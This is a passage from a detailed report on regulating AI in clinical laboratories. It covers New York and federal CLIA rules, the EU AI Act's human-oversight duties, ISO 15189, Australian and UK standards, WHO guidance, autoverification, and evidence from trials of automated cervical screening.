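New York reportedly requires a licensed pathologist to examine the slide images when a laboratory uses AI on them. If so, it states explicitly what the federal tissue rule only implies. Laboratories should get the current wording from the Wadsworth Center before they design a review step. If the pathologist has to examine the slide rather than only confirm the algorithm's output, the review could take as long as reading the slide without AI.

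The New York State Department of Health's *Specialty Requirements by Category* (2026) also limits a screener to 80 gynaecological slides in 24 hours, compared with 100 under federal rules. The laboratory director can raise the limit to 96 for an experienced screener with a good record, but must notify the state. These limits apply whether the screener works manually or with an FDA-approved semi-automated device. Screeners who start using such a device need a performance assessment every three months for the first year, instead of every six months.

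In August 2026 the department proposed replacing the limit of 80 slides with the federal limit of 100 and removing the procedure for exceptions. It would keep the quarterly assessments, which are a sensible precaution because screeners used to searching whole slides must learn a different task when a machine selects what they examine. The proposal would also base the limit on hours spent examining slides, excluding breaks and other duties, so a screener with four hours at the microscope could examine up to 50 slides.

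New York's General Systems Standards, in force since February 2026, allow laboratories to use a code on the final report to show where a remote reviewer examined the digital results.

### CMS asks where laboratory testing ends

On July 16, 2026, CMS and the CDC published a request for information on how to update the CLIA regulations. It changed no rules. Secondary sources disagree on its page number in the Federal Register. *CMS RFI* (2026), a post on the health policy blog Discoveries in Health Policy, gives page 43586 of volume 91, while *The Future of Lab Compliance* (2026), from the law firm Bond, Schoeneck & King, gives page 32097. Searching by the file code, CMS-3485-NC, is safer.

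Its sixth topic is AI in interpretation. The agencies ask what part software plays in interpreting "histopathology slides or results", and whether CLIA should address automation, cloud analytics and AI in complex tests. They also ask how laboratories verify the software, image quality, computers and monitors. Innolitics says that makers often test only the model and assume that someone else controls the image and the display. The monitor also affects the human check, because a pathologist reviewing the AI's work on a poor screen may miss the same faint cells that the algorithm missed.

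The seventh topic is "data-only facilities", which never handle a specimen. For example, a hospital in Ohio might stain and scan a biopsy, then send the image to a company in California whose algorithm calculates the risk that the cancer will return. The score goes into the patient's report. The hospital has a CLIA certificate, and the question is whether the company needs one too. Discoveries in Health Policy's *Tying Together* (2026) explains that CLIA covers laboratories that share a specimen to produce one result, but it is unclear whether that extends to sharing an image.

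Which rules apply depends largely on what counts as "materials derived from the human body", the phrase that defines a laboratory's work in the CLIA statute. In November 2022 the government's advisory committee on CLIA recommended that the phrase include images, genetic sequences and other data from a specimen. According to the committee's April 2023 table of recommendations, CMS and the CDC were working out "a path forward". More than three years later, the two agencies were still asking what the phrase should cover.

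If the company in California needed a certificate, it would also need a laboratory director, verified performance and proper records. If it didn't, the hospital would have to make sure these requirements were met, using whatever information the company chose to share. Innolitics recommends that, whatever CMS decides, companies identify who controls updates, approves the final result and handles failures, and hospitals should want the same answers in the contract.

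Comments closed on September 14, 2026. Any change to the regulations would still need a formal proposal and another round of comments.

### Professional bodies disagree about new rules

CAP told the agencies that CLIA is already an adequate baseline. In its summary, *CLIA's future is on the table* (2026), it asks them to keep the regulations technology-neutral and let laboratories adopt AI under the existing specialties. It also repeats its position that diagnosis belongs to pathologists. The current tissue rule already largely reflects that position, which may be one reason CAP sees little need for new text.

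CAP argues that laboratories can't adequately validate or monitor an AI system if the developer withholds essential information as proprietary. This is a serious problem for a laboratory director, who is responsible for the results but has no power under CLIA to make a developer disclose anything, and neutral rules wouldn't solve it.

The Association for Diagnostics & Laboratory Medicine (ADLM) wants CLIA to address AI explicitly. In a February 2026 position statement, ADLM also called for experts to agree on validation standards and warned that algorithms trained on unrepresentative data could harm patients. In its September reply to the request, which it announced in a press release (ADLM, 2026), ADLM again called for updates to CLIA to make AI in laboratories safe and reliable.

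AMP's main request is that CLIA require proof of clinical validity. The performance figures in section 493.1253 mostly concern analytical validity, or whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. Clinical validity is whether the result reliably indicates the patient's condition. For example, an algorithm might count dividing cells in a tumour very accurately, but the count is only useful if it helps predict how the cancer will behave.

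AMP believes CMS could add this requirement without a new law, because the statute already calls for standards that make tests "valid and reliable". It would accept many kinds of evidence, from clinical trials to published literature. AMP also says molecular laboratories already confirm clinical validity as good practice, so the rule would mainly affect those that don't.

The proposal on clinical validity is probably the most useful of these for human verification, because it covers something the reviewer can't check. A pathologist can recount the dividing cells on a slide but can't tell from one patient's slide whether a risk score of 0.7 means what the developer says it does, so somebody has to establish that beforehand.

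### The dispute over Medicare payment

According to Discoveries in Health Policy, two rules that CMS proposed in July 2026 would take ten tests off the Clinical Laboratory Fee Schedule, Medicare's price list for laboratory tests. These tests use software to analyse existing data, such as a slide image. Medicare would pay hospitals for them through its general system for outpatient care, and its regional contractors would set the price elsewhere. CMS reasoned that computational pathology, taken alone, is not a clinical laboratory service and does not fall under CLIA. It was therefore assuming an answer to the questions it was still preparing about data-only facilities.

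According to Discoveries in Health Policy (2026), the American Clinical Laboratory Association, a trade group, objects that an image of a specimen still comes from the specimen and that the algorithm may be essential to producing a meaningful result. The association wants CMS to finish its CLIA inquiry before it reclassifies anything. AMP also calls the change premature. According to an August 2026 post on the same blog, CAP places clinical AI under the CLIA laboratory director and its own accreditation requirements.

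ADLM is more worried about safety. It warns that separating an algorithm from the laboratory that produced its data, without equivalent quality rules, could lead doctors to act on unreliable information. ADLM says that if CMS wants facilities outside CLIA to do this work, CMS should first specify how they will validate their data, monitor performance and report results. It asks CMS to withdraw the proposal.

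These groups have money at stake, since their members bill Medicare for laboratory tests, but their objection to the order of events is a good one. CMS is asking whether data-only analysis needs a CLIA certificate, and it shouldn't base a payment rule on the answer before it has read the replies.

The risk is greatest for results that never pass through a pathologist's report. The tissue rule would still require a pathologist to sign the diagnosis of a prostate biopsy, however Medicare classified the software. But a company could send a risk score based on the same slide directly to the oncologist. If that score is not a laboratory result, CLIA does not require a director, performance verification or a corrected report when the score is wrong. FDA rules might still apply to the software, but they do not require a qualified person to be in charge of each day's results.

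CMS usually publishes the final versions of these two payment rules in November, and they take effect the following January. CMS can drop or change a proposal after reading the comments, so laboratories that bill for such analyses should check the final 2027 rules.

### A bill that would put digital analysis under CLIA

Congress could settle much of this. Representative Neal Dunn of Florida introduced H.R. 8890, the *Enhancing Clinical Laboratory Innovation and Access Act of 2026*, on May 19, 2026. The bill would define a laboratory to include a facility that analyses "patient-specific digital laboratory data" for clinical use, and lists digital images of glass slides as an example. The company in California would be a laboratory under this definition.

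The bill would also write into law the main result of the 2025 court ruling, that CLIA governs LDTs instead of the FDA's device rules. This would hold even if the test's software ran outside the laboratory or another company had developed part of the test, as long as the laboratory took responsibility for meeting the requirements. A laboratory could build an LDT around a purchased model running on someone else's servers, but a test protocol that a company sold to unrelated laboratories would not qualify as an LDT.

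In exchange, laboratories would need "reasonable assurance" of both analytical and clinical validity, starting two years after the bill became law. They could support clinical validity with a clinical study, or with published literature or clinical guidelines alone. That standard is fairly low for an image algorithm, whose accuracy can change with the local stain and scanner. Laboratories could also seek an optional endorsement from an approved outside body, and approval by New York State would count as one.

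The error reports may be the most valuable part for studying human verification. A laboratory would have five days to report an undetected wrong result from a laboratory-developed test (LDT) if it appeared to have caused a death or posed an imminent threat to public health, and would report other serious harm quarterly. An AI error that a reviewer approved would qualify if it caused serious enough harm, so the reports could show how often human checks fail in practice. However, they would cover only LDTs, and only errors that the laboratory later discovered.

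In an April 2025 letter, a year before the bill appeared, CAP argued against rewriting the statute. It said that the existing law was flexible enough and that new costs could force community and rural laboratories to close. The bill went to the House committees on Energy and Commerce and on Ways and Means. It will lapse unless both chambers pass it before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

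## Which rules apply in Europe, the United Kingdom, Australia and internationally

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires that people can oversee a high-risk AI system effectively. Unlike CLIA, which specifies who must sign a biopsy report, it mostly lets the maker and the laboratory decide how. The most specific international rules on releasing results are in ISO 15189, a laboratory accreditation standard. Australia has added AI to its pathology standards, while the United Kingdom relies mainly on guidance. The World Health Organization (WHO) wants people to stay in control of medical decisions, but in one case it has recommended that software may replace the human reader.

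### What the maker must build in

Under the AI Act, the company that develops a system is the provider and the organisation that uses it is the deployer. For a Pap screening system, these would usually be the manufacturer and the laboratory. The act's rule on human oversight (European Commission, *Article 14*, as amended in July 2026) mostly binds the provider.

Paragraph 1 requires the provider to design the system, including its screens and controls, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Under paragraph 2, oversight must reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, even when people misuse the system in foreseeable ways. It is foreseeable that a tired cytologist will skim the last few galleries of a shift, so the maker of a gallery system should plan for that.

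Paragraph 3 requires oversight to suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. The provider can build measures into the product, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, the software might keep a case open until the cytologist has opened every row of the gallery, or the instructions might require the laboratory to have a microbiologist look at every plate.

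Paragraph 4 lists what the people overseeing the system must be able to do, as far as is "appropriate and proportionate".

| Clause | What the overseer must be able to do | Example in a Pap laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| 14(4)(a) | Understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice anomalies | Know which kinds of abnormal cell the software tends to leave out |
| 14(4)(b) | Remain aware of automation bias | Remember that a normal gallery can come from an abnormal slide |
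| 14(4)(c) | Interpret the output correctly | Know what an image's position in the gallery means |
| 14(4)(d) | Decide not to use the system, or override its output | Read the glass slide under the microscope instead |
| 14(4)(e) | Stop the system safely | Halt scanning when a batch of stain has failed |

Laws rarely mention automation bias by name, as clause (b) does, but the clause only requires the provider to enable people to "remain aware" of the tendency. A page in the manual and a training video might be enough. Training reduces the bias but doesn't remove it, and the provider doesn't control how many slides a laboratory expects a cytologist to read in a day.

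*Effectively* is just as hard to define. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a continuing challenge in setting clear standards for when oversight is effective or when overseers recognise automation bias. A laboratory therefore has no pass mark, such as a minimum share of AI errors that its reviewers must catch.

### Article 14 does not require a signature on each result

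Article 14 requires people to confirm individual outputs only for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. Under paragraph 5, at least two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control.

An instrument that screens out negative urine cultures could therefore probably comply without a microbiologist looking at every plate. Staff would need to be able to monitor the instrument, open any plate image, reverse its decision and switch it off. Clause (d) fits this reading least well, because it refers to overriding the output "in any particular situation", and staff can't override a decision they never see. The clause requires that people be able to intervene and doesn't say they must consider it every time, but a regulator could read it more strictly.

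A provider can still make individual review compulsory by writing it into the instructions. The effect is much the same as with FDA-authorised products in the United States.

### What the laboratory must do

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the laboratory to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A junior technologist who can see that a result is wrong but needs a manager's permission to change it arguably lacks the necessary authority. A pathologist who has no time to reopen flagged slides may also lack the necessary support.

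If the laboratory controls the data going into the system, it must make sure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the intended purpose. For slide images, this would probably cover staining and scanning. The laboratory must also monitor the system and tell the provider about problems. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must inform the provider or distributor and the authorities, and stop using it. It must report serious incidents immediately.

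The laboratory must keep the system's automatic logs that it controls for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose requires it. Six months is too short for cancer screening, because a woman with a missed precancer might not develop symptoms for years, and by then the laboratory could have deleted the record of what the software showed the cytologist. For comparison, the Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care's *Pathology Standards* page gives a retention period of six years for the digital images used in semi-automated Pap screening.

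Article 26 also requires some deployers to tell people that they are subject to a high-risk AI system. That duty covers the uses listed in the act's Annex III, such as hiring and exams. Laboratory software usually becomes high-risk by another route, so this duty won't require a European laboratory to tell patients about its AI.

### Which laboratory software is high-risk

These duties apply only to high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Article 6* classes an AI system as high-risk if it is a regulated product or a safety component of one, and if product law requires an independent body to assess it before sale.

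The In Vitro Diagnostic Regulation (IVDR) is the product law relevant to laboratories. It covers tests on human specimens and the software that interprets them, and sorts products into four classes, from A (lowest risk) to D. Organisations called notified bodies assess products in classes B, C and D, and sterile products in class A. Guidance from the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group, MDCG (2025), therefore treats AI in classes B, C and D as high-risk, and non-sterile class A products as not high-risk.

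Software for diagnosing cancer is class C, and a culture-plate reader would probably be at least class B. So almost any commercial algorithm that helps make a diagnosis from a specimen will be high-risk, whether or not a person checks its output.

Software inside an analyser may be only a component, so its classification needs closer examination. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would treat it as a safety component if its purpose is to prevent harm, or if its failure, including false negatives or drift, would endanger someone's health. A module that picks out suspicious blood cells would probably qualify, even if the maker advertises it as a way to save time, but one that predicts when to reorder reagents probably would not.

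### The duties start in August 2028

The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the EU's AI Act, appeared in the Official Journal on July 24, 2026 and took effect three days later, according to the National Law Review. Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the law, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows that Articles 14 and 26 will apply to AI in regulated products from August 2, 2028, a year later than originally planned.

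Systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly. A private laboratory could buy an algorithm in early 2028 and use it for years without either article applying. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design stays the same, although the act is unclear about whether this includes every public hospital. Laboratories buying software before the deadline can ask for the information in Article 14 as a term of the contract. A maker that plans to keep selling in Europe will have to prepare it anyway.

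The amendment also lets the Commission limit some duties where the IVDR already gives equivalent protection. The Commission must specify these limits by August 2, 2027. The provision covers Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, so the Commission could narrow Article 14 for makers of laboratory software. It doesn't cover Article 26, so the laboratory's own duties under that article would stay unchanged.

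### A revised IVDR could change this again

In December 2025 the Commission proposed simplifying the rules for medical devices and laboratory tests. The UK government's *Explanatory Memorandum for COM(2025) 1023* notes that the proposal would also amend Annex I of the AI Act, which lists the product laws that can make a system high-risk. The Commission wanted to move the IVDR from Section A of that list to Section B. Only a few provisions of the act apply directly to Section B products, and Articles 14 and 26 are not among them.

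Parliament and the member states decided against the move when they negotiated the Omnibus in May 2026, according to *Healthcare and Life Sciences*, a guide by the law firm Gleiss Lutz. The amended act still lists the IVDR in Section A. But the December proposal is a separate bill, and the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) expected the overlap between the two sets of rules to be settled mainly through that bill.

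The bill is not yet law. Parliament's public health committee approved a version that largely keeps the Commission's text, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported in late November that the full Parliament would vote in December. The 2028 duties stand until a final law changes Annex I, so laboratories should check whether it does.

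The revision could also affect human oversight indirectly. *Medizinprodukte*, a statement from TÜV-Verband, the German association of testing bodies, criticises the member states' position because it would mean fewer independent checks. The association's members earn money from such checks, but the criticism matters here because high-risk status depends on the checks. If the final law let some diagnostic software onto the market without assessment by a notified body, that software would no longer be high-risk, even with the IVDR still in Section A.

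### Tests that a European laboratory makes for itself

The IVDR exempts tests that health institutions make and use in-house from most of its requirements. No notified body assesses these tests, so MDCG does not treat AI in them as high-risk. A hospital that trains its own tumour detector would therefore avoid Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act, much as an American laboratory avoids FDA review for a laboratory-developed test.

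The European exemption has a condition that the American one lacks. Citeline's *EU Guidance Details When In-House Devices Are Exempt From MDR and IVDR* explains that the exemption applies only if no equivalent product with a CE mark, which shows that a product meets EU law, can meet the needs of the patients concerned. A 2024 amendment postponed this condition to the end of 2030. After that, a hospital with an in-house detector would have to justify not buying a commercial one. It could argue that the commercial detector performs worse on the hospital's slides, which is plausible given how much Hologic's results varied between sites, but it would need to test both detectors.

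The hospital also can't transfer the test to another legal entity or make it on an industrial scale. Its laboratory must comply with ISO 15189 or the equivalent national rules.

### ISO 15189 allows both review and automatic release

ISO 15189 is the international standard for quality and competence in medical laboratories. It is voluntary, but many governments and health systems require laboratories to meet it. The current edition was published in 2022.

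Clause 7.4.1.2 requires authorised staff to review results before release. They compare the results with quality controls and, where appropriate, with clinical information and the patient's earlier results. The laboratory must specify who releases results and to whom.

Clause 7.4.1.5 allows laboratories to automate the selection, review, release and reporting of results, as long as they have procedures to control it. The laboratory must specify and approve the criteria for release, validate them before use, review them regularly and verify them again after the reporting system changes. The staff responsible for authorising results must understand the criteria. Results held for manual review must be identifiable, with a record of who reviewed them and when, as appropriate. Staff must be able to suspend automatic release quickly.

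These conditions suit conventional autoverification better than a learned model. Anyone in the laboratory can understand a rule that holds back every potassium result above 6 mmol/L. It's much less clear what it means to understand the criteria of a network that weighs 38 laboratory variables together, as the system from Zhu and colleagues does. A laboratory could at least explain the threshold it chose, the kinds of report the model holds back and how often the model wrongly releases a report.

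The automation clause in ISO 15189 doesn't exclude any type of result from automatic release, so the standard alone would not stop a laboratory from automating a cancer diagnosis. Any prohibition would have to come from national law, the product's instructions or professional rules.

### Australia assigns responsibility for AI-assisted results

Australia's rules address AI in pathology more directly than CLIA or ISO 15189. The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care's *National Pathology Standards* (2026) will apply from July 2027. Pathology practices must comply with them to provide services funded by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance.

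Action 8.07 requires each practice to define who is responsible for "reviewing, correcting where necessary, and approving AI-assisted results". The practice must also train staff to use AI, understand its limits and exercise clinical judgement when reviewing its output. Where clinically appropriate, it must tell patients about the use of AI in interpreting tests or writing reports. Telling patients does not reduce the medical practitioner's responsibility for accurate results.

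This wording implies that somebody reviews AI-assisted results, but it doesn't specify whether that person must examine each one or can approve criteria for a whole group. It also doesn't reserve the task for pathologists, because responsibility falls under the practice's system of supervision and delegation. Action 3.02 requires a medical practitioner to supervise every test, but that practitioner can delegate parts of the testing to a clinical scientist. Under the standards' definition of delegation, the practitioner keeps ultimate responsibility.

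Where no Australian standard covers a point, practices must follow ISO 15189, which could include its conditions for automatic release. The Commission's general advice is that if a standard doesn't specify a method, the practice should choose one through a documented risk assessment and be ready to justify it to assessors. A practice that wants software to release negative cultures would use that assessment to explain why nobody needs to examine the plates.

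Other actions cover the software itself. Action 8.06 requires a practice to evaluate an AI system before clinical use and monitor it afterwards. If the developer trained the system on data from patients outside Australia, the practice must evaluate it on data relevant to its own patients and document any limitations. Commercial software must be on the national register of therapeutic goods. Action 2.04 requires practices to test changes to regulated software before using the changed version on patients, and action 1.09 requires a management system for AI similar to the one described in the international standard ISO 42001.

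### The United Kingdom relies mostly on guidance

The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates products and does not decide who signs a laboratory report. In Great Britain, AI for laboratory tests comes under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which derive from an older EU directive. These rules let makers of most laboratory tests declare their own products compliant without an independent assessment. The MHRA has been preparing stricter rules, so a laboratory should ask vendors which rules their product was assessed under. Northern Ireland follows the EU's IVDR.

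The MHRA's most relevant guidance is a set of ten non-binding principles for machine learning in medical devices, which it published with the FDA and Health Canada in 2021. One is that developers should focus on how well the person and the AI perform together, instead of testing the model alone. In September 2025 the MHRA launched a national commission to advise on regulating AI in healthcare.

In its 2023 statement, described earlier, the Royal College of Pathologists says more about the person's role. Its advice has no legal force, but a court could consider it when judging whether a pathologist was negligent.

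NHS laboratories generally seek accreditation to ISO 15189. Its clauses on review and release are the closest thing to a UK rule for most of their results.

### WHO's general principle and its exception for tuberculosis

WHO's 2021 guidance, *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health*, sets out six principles. The first is to protect human autonomy, which WHO takes to mean that people should remain in control of health systems and medical decisions. WHO also recommends human supervision at critical points when organisations develop and use AI, but not a signature on every output. The guidance does not bind governments or laboratories.

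In the same year, WHO recommended that software may replace human readers of digital chest X-rays when health services screen people aged 15 or over for tuberculosis. The recommendation also covers triage (deciding which people with symptoms need further tests). WHO made it conditional and rated the certainty of the evidence as low.

WHO's main reason for not requiring a human reader was that many places with a lot of tuberculosis have too few people trained to read X-rays. Requiring one there may mean that nobody gets an X-ray. Human readers also disagree with each other considerably, so they are not a very reliable standard for judging the software. WHO's reviewers compared three programs with human readers and found similar accuracy.

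People with a suspicious X-ray go on to have a sputum test, which can correct a false alarm. But people with tuberculosis whose X-rays the software wrongly clears may never have that test. Programmes can reduce this risk by lowering the software's threshold, though more people will then need sputum tests.

The same reasoning about chest X-rays can also apply to laboratory tests. It is strongest where reviewers are scarce, the software is about as accurate as they are, and a second test follows a positive result. It would not support automatically releasing a prostate cancer diagnosis in a well-staffed hospital, because the next step could be surgery.

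| Jurisdiction or body | Who must review | What they must review | Legal force | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, AI Act | Competent, trained people chosen by the laboratory | The system's operation; each result only if the maker's instructions say so | Binding for high-risk AI | August 2, 2028 |
| EU, in-house tests | Set by ISO 15189 or national rules | Set by ISO 15189 or national rules | Binding condition of the IVDR exemption | In force; test of equivalent products from end of 2030 |
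| ISO 15189:2022 | Authorised laboratory staff | Results before release, unless validated criteria release them automatically | Voluntary unless law, funders or contracts require it | 2022 |
| Australia | People named in the practice's delegation framework, under a supervising medical practitioner | AI-assisted results; the standards don't say whether one by one | Condition of Medicare funding | July 2027 |
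| UK, MHRA | Not specified | Developers should test the person and AI together | Principles are guidance; product rules are binding | 2021 principles |
| UK, Royal College of Pathologists | A human expert | The full diagnostic report | Professional advice | 2023; consulting on a new statement in 2026 |
| WHO, general guidance | People, at critical points | Medical decisions and the use of AI | Advice | 2021 |
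| WHO, tuberculosis screening | Nobody; software may replace the reader | Chest X-rays of people aged 15 or over | Conditional recommendation | 2021 |

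## Deciding which results a person must see

For most blood tests and cultures, the law lets the laboratory director decide whether anyone looks at a result before release. There are four basic arrangements. To compare them, suppose software processes 1,000 results a day, ten of which are wrong, and flags 100 results, including nine of the wrong ones.

### Four arrangements

A person can review every result, which takes 1,000 reviews a day. Only this arrangement always gives someone a chance to catch an error the software missed. In *An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting* (2026), three NHS centres in England used AI this way for prostate biopsies. When the AI acted as a second reader, it led pathologists to change the diagnosis or grade for 21 of 386 patients, and five of those changes could have affected treatment. Reviewing everything takes staff time,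 and reviewers who see 99 correct results for every wrong one may stop looking carefully.

If a person reviews only the results the software flags, the workload drops to 100 reviews a day. However, one wrong result goes out each day, and the laboratory has no routine way of detecting it.

Adding a random 5% sample of the 900 unflagged results means another 45 reviews a day. The sample would include the missed error on about one working day in 20, so it does little to protect individual patients. But after 250 working days, staff would have checked 11,250 unflagged results and found about 12 errors, enough for a rough estimate of how often the software misses one.

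Finally, the system can release all results, including abnormal ones, without human review. Bedside glucose meters already do this by showing the number directly to the nurse. This works best when the next step after an abnormal result needs no interpretation, as in tuberculosis screening, where a suspicious X-ray leads to a sputum test.

### How autoverification works

Most autoverification follows the second arrangement. *The effect of auto-verification on turnaround time* (Çinpolat, 2026) describes the rules at a university hospital in Çanakkale, Turkey, in unusual detail. The software applies all the rules at once and holds a result if it breaks any of them.

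Take an invented outpatient with a potassium of 4.9 mmol/L, whose last result, three weeks earlier, was 4.2. The hospital's rules would treat the new result as follows:

1. The analyser's control samples gave acceptable values, so the result passes.
2. The analyser reported no clot, carryover from another sample or other fault.
3. The serum indices, which measure interference from things like burst red cells, are within limits. This matters because burst cells leak potassium.
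4. The result is inside the reference interval, typically about 3.5 to 5.1 mmol/L, and is therefore nowhere near a critical value.
5. The result is consistent with the patient's other results.
6. The result has risen by 16.7% since the last test. The limit for potassium is 14.4%, so the software holds it.

The last step is the delta check. The hospital calculates its limit, the reference change value, with this formula:

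RCV = 1.96 × √2 × √(CV_A² + CV_W²)

CV_A is the analyser's own variation, and CV_W is the normal variation within one person, both in per cent. The formula includes √2 because both the old and the new result vary. For potassium, a combined variation of about 5.2% gives the limit of 14.4%. With the factor of 1.96, about one in 20 comparisons will exceed the limit even if nothing about the patient has changed.

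A specialist then sees the potassium result along with the delta check that stopped it. The value is normal, so nobody would have questioned it without that check. The useful questions are whether the blood came from the right patient and whether the patient has started a drug that raises potassium.

Step 5 can catch a more dramatic error, contamination with potassium EDTA, which some blood tubes contain to stop clotting by binding calcium. If a little of it gets into the wrong tube, potassium appears dangerously high and calcium low. The hospital's software therefore holds any potassium result above 7 mmol/L if calcium, magnesium or the enzyme alkaline phosphatase is low.

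The system automatically released 71% of individual results, but it released every result for only 21% of tubes, because a tube usually supplies several tests and a person must step in if even one result is held. The release rate ranged from 97.7% for LDL cholesterol to 23.5% for pro-BNP, a marker of heart failure. The median turnaround time fell by 12 minutes for routine tests and six minutes for emergency tests. The share of results that missed the laboratory's time target fell only from 6.4% to 5.8%, so the case for autoverification depends more on staff time than on speed.

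The hospital followed two guidelines from the Clinical and Laboratory Standards Institute (CLSI), which writes consensus standards for laboratories. *Autoverification of Clinical Laboratory Test Results* (2006) gives a general framework for designing and validating the rules. *Autoverification of Medical Laboratory Results for Specific Disciplines* (2019), which CLSI reaffirmed unchanged in June 2025, adds advice for areas such as chemistry, blood counts, clotting and urinalysis. It excludes microbiology and anatomic pathology, so it doesn't help a director decide whether software may clear culture plates or biopsies.

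The New York State Department of Health's *Clinical Laboratory Standards of Practice* (2026) are more explicit about tissue. Only a licensed pathologist may release tissue and cytology reports, except that a cytotechnologist may release a negative Pap test. The state left this rule unchanged when it adopted revised reporting standards on February 12, 2026. For automated release, the standards require the laboratory director, or someone the director has delegated in writing, to approve the procedures. That requirement doesn't distinguish between written rules and learned models, so a director could approve either for blood tests.

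The revision added guidance barring remote review of digital cytology slides. This took effect on March 23, according to the New York State Department of Health's *Comments and Responses to Proposed Reporting Standards*. A cytologist handling New York specimens therefore can't review AI galleries from home, whatever CMS decides.

### When a learned model replaces the rules

A learned model can weigh many results together and can also use analyser signals that never appear on the report. *Optimizing Laboratory Autoverification in Complete Blood Count Testing Using Machine Learning* (Srirujee and Chokchaipermpoonphol, 2026) compared the two approaches on 63,201 blood counts from a hospital in southern Thailand. A count needed review if it involved immature or atypical white cells or clumped platelets, or if the analyser's breakdown of white cell types differed too much from a manual count.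 About 31% of the counts needed review.

The researchers trained three kinds of model on 80% of the counts and tested them on the rest. XGBoost, which builds a series of decision trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones, performed best. The researchers tested it at two settings, meant to catch 95% and 97.5% of the counts that needed review. The table shows the results per 1,000 blood counts, 309 of which need review.

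| System | Held for a person | Held unnecessarily | Released but needed review |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hospital's written rules | 651 | 376 | 34 |
| XGBoost, 95% setting | 422 | 128 | 15 |
| XGBoost, 97.5% setting | 516 | 215 | 8 |

The model did better on both kinds of error at either setting, but the hospital's rules were a weak baseline. The paper cites an autoverification system elsewhere that caught every problem count and correctly released 77.6% of the sound ones, though its definition of a problem may have been different. Some of the model's advantage might disappear if the hospital wrote better rules.

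Some errors also matter much more than others. Of the 19,540 counts that needed review, 18,703 had a discrepancy in the white cell breakdown, which for neutrophils meant a difference of more than 5%. Only 358 had blasts, the immature cells seen in acute leukaemia. The sensitivity figure weights both problems equally. A director would want to know how many of the eight or fifteen released counts contained blasts.

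The three inputs that most influenced the model were the analyser's own warnings about white cells, so the model had mainly learned which existing warnings mattered. It did not use delta checks because it couldn't handle patients with no earlier result. The study didn't test whether the model's performance lasted.

A learned model's score also gives the reviewer much less to investigate than a written rule does. In Çanakkale, the specialist knows that a delta check stopped the potassium result and can look into that, whereas a model might provide only a score of 0.83. Laboratories can avoid part of this problem by keeping written rules for the most dangerous findings, such as critical values and suspected blasts, and using the model to sort only the remaining results. The system from Zhu and colleagues, described earlier, also combined rules with a model.

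### Cervical screening and the slides nobody reads

Cervical screening has given laboratories more experience with slides that no person reads than any other area of pathology. According to *Digital Imaging in Cytopathology* (2011), companies have built some automated screeners that work without a cytotechnologist and others that work interactively with one.

The FDA approved two machines in the 1990s, PapNet and the AutoPap 300 QC. Neither is still on the market, but AutoPap's successor became FocalPoint, made by Becton Dickinson. FocalPoint ranks slides by how likely they are to contain abnormal cells. It marks up to a quarter of them "no further review", and the laboratory can report these as negative without anyone reading them. For the rest, it directs a screener to ten small areas of each slide. Hologic's competing ThinPrep Imaging System directs a screener to 22 areas of every slide,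 so no slide is reported unread. With either machine, a screener who sees anything abnormal then examines the whole slide.

*MAVARIC* (Kitchener, Blanks and colleagues, 2011) reports a large randomised UK trial of both machines. The trial included 72,837 samples from women in Greater Manchester, taken between 2006 and 2009. One-third of the slides were read only manually. The other two-thirds were read both manually and with machine assistance, and the worse result decided the woman's care. Manual readers did not know which slides would also have an assisted reading. Women with high-grade abnormalities, or with milder ones and a positive test for human papillomavirus (HPV), went for a closer examination of the cervix. Biopsies then showed who had CIN2 or worse, the precancer that doctors usually treat.

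Among slides read both ways, 707 came from women with CIN2 or worse. Manual reading found 660 of these and assisted reading found 608, so assisted reading was 8% less sensitive (95% confidence interval 5% to 11%). For CIN3 or worse, it was 5% less sensitive. Assisted reading produced slightly fewer false alarms and let screeners get through 60% to 80% more slides a day. Kitchener and colleagues had not expected the loss of sensitivity and recommended against introducing the machines.

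Reviewers then re-examined 61 cases that assisted reading had missed. In 46 of them, the machine had shown the abnormal cells, but the screener had failed to recognise them. Some of these cells were at the edge of the picture, and others were hard to judge without the rest of the slide. In the other 15 cases, the reviewers saw nothing abnormal in the areas shown. A better cell finder would address only this smaller group. Screeners also found the assisted work more monotonous.

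FocalPoint marked 4,569 of 20,882 slides (22%) for no further review. These slides included only ten of the 321 known cases of CIN2 or worse. In routine screening samples, they included two of 222 such cases, or less than 1%. Four of the ten cases were CIN3 or worse, including one early invasive cancer.

The laboratory also gave the unread slides a rapid review, in which a screener looks over the whole slide in about 90 seconds. Screeners flagged 26 slides, but the worst disease among those women was CIN1, a mild change that often disappears without treatment. They missed all four serious cases. A quick human check of such slides may therefore add work without adding much safety.

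The true miss rate could be higher, because women whose readings were all negative generally didn't have a biopsy. A precancer that both the machine and the manual reader missed would not appear in the figures. The result may also not apply to screening today, because England now tests for HPV first and examines cells only from women who test positive. Those slides contain far more disease, so any group of unread slides probably would too.

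Among the newer digital systems, Genius still requires the cytologist to review every gallery. A pathologist also read each case in *Assessment of the efficiency and accuracy of an artificial intelligence assistive system* (2025), which tested a system called AICyte. AICyte cut one pathologist's mean reading time from 137 to 44 seconds a slide.

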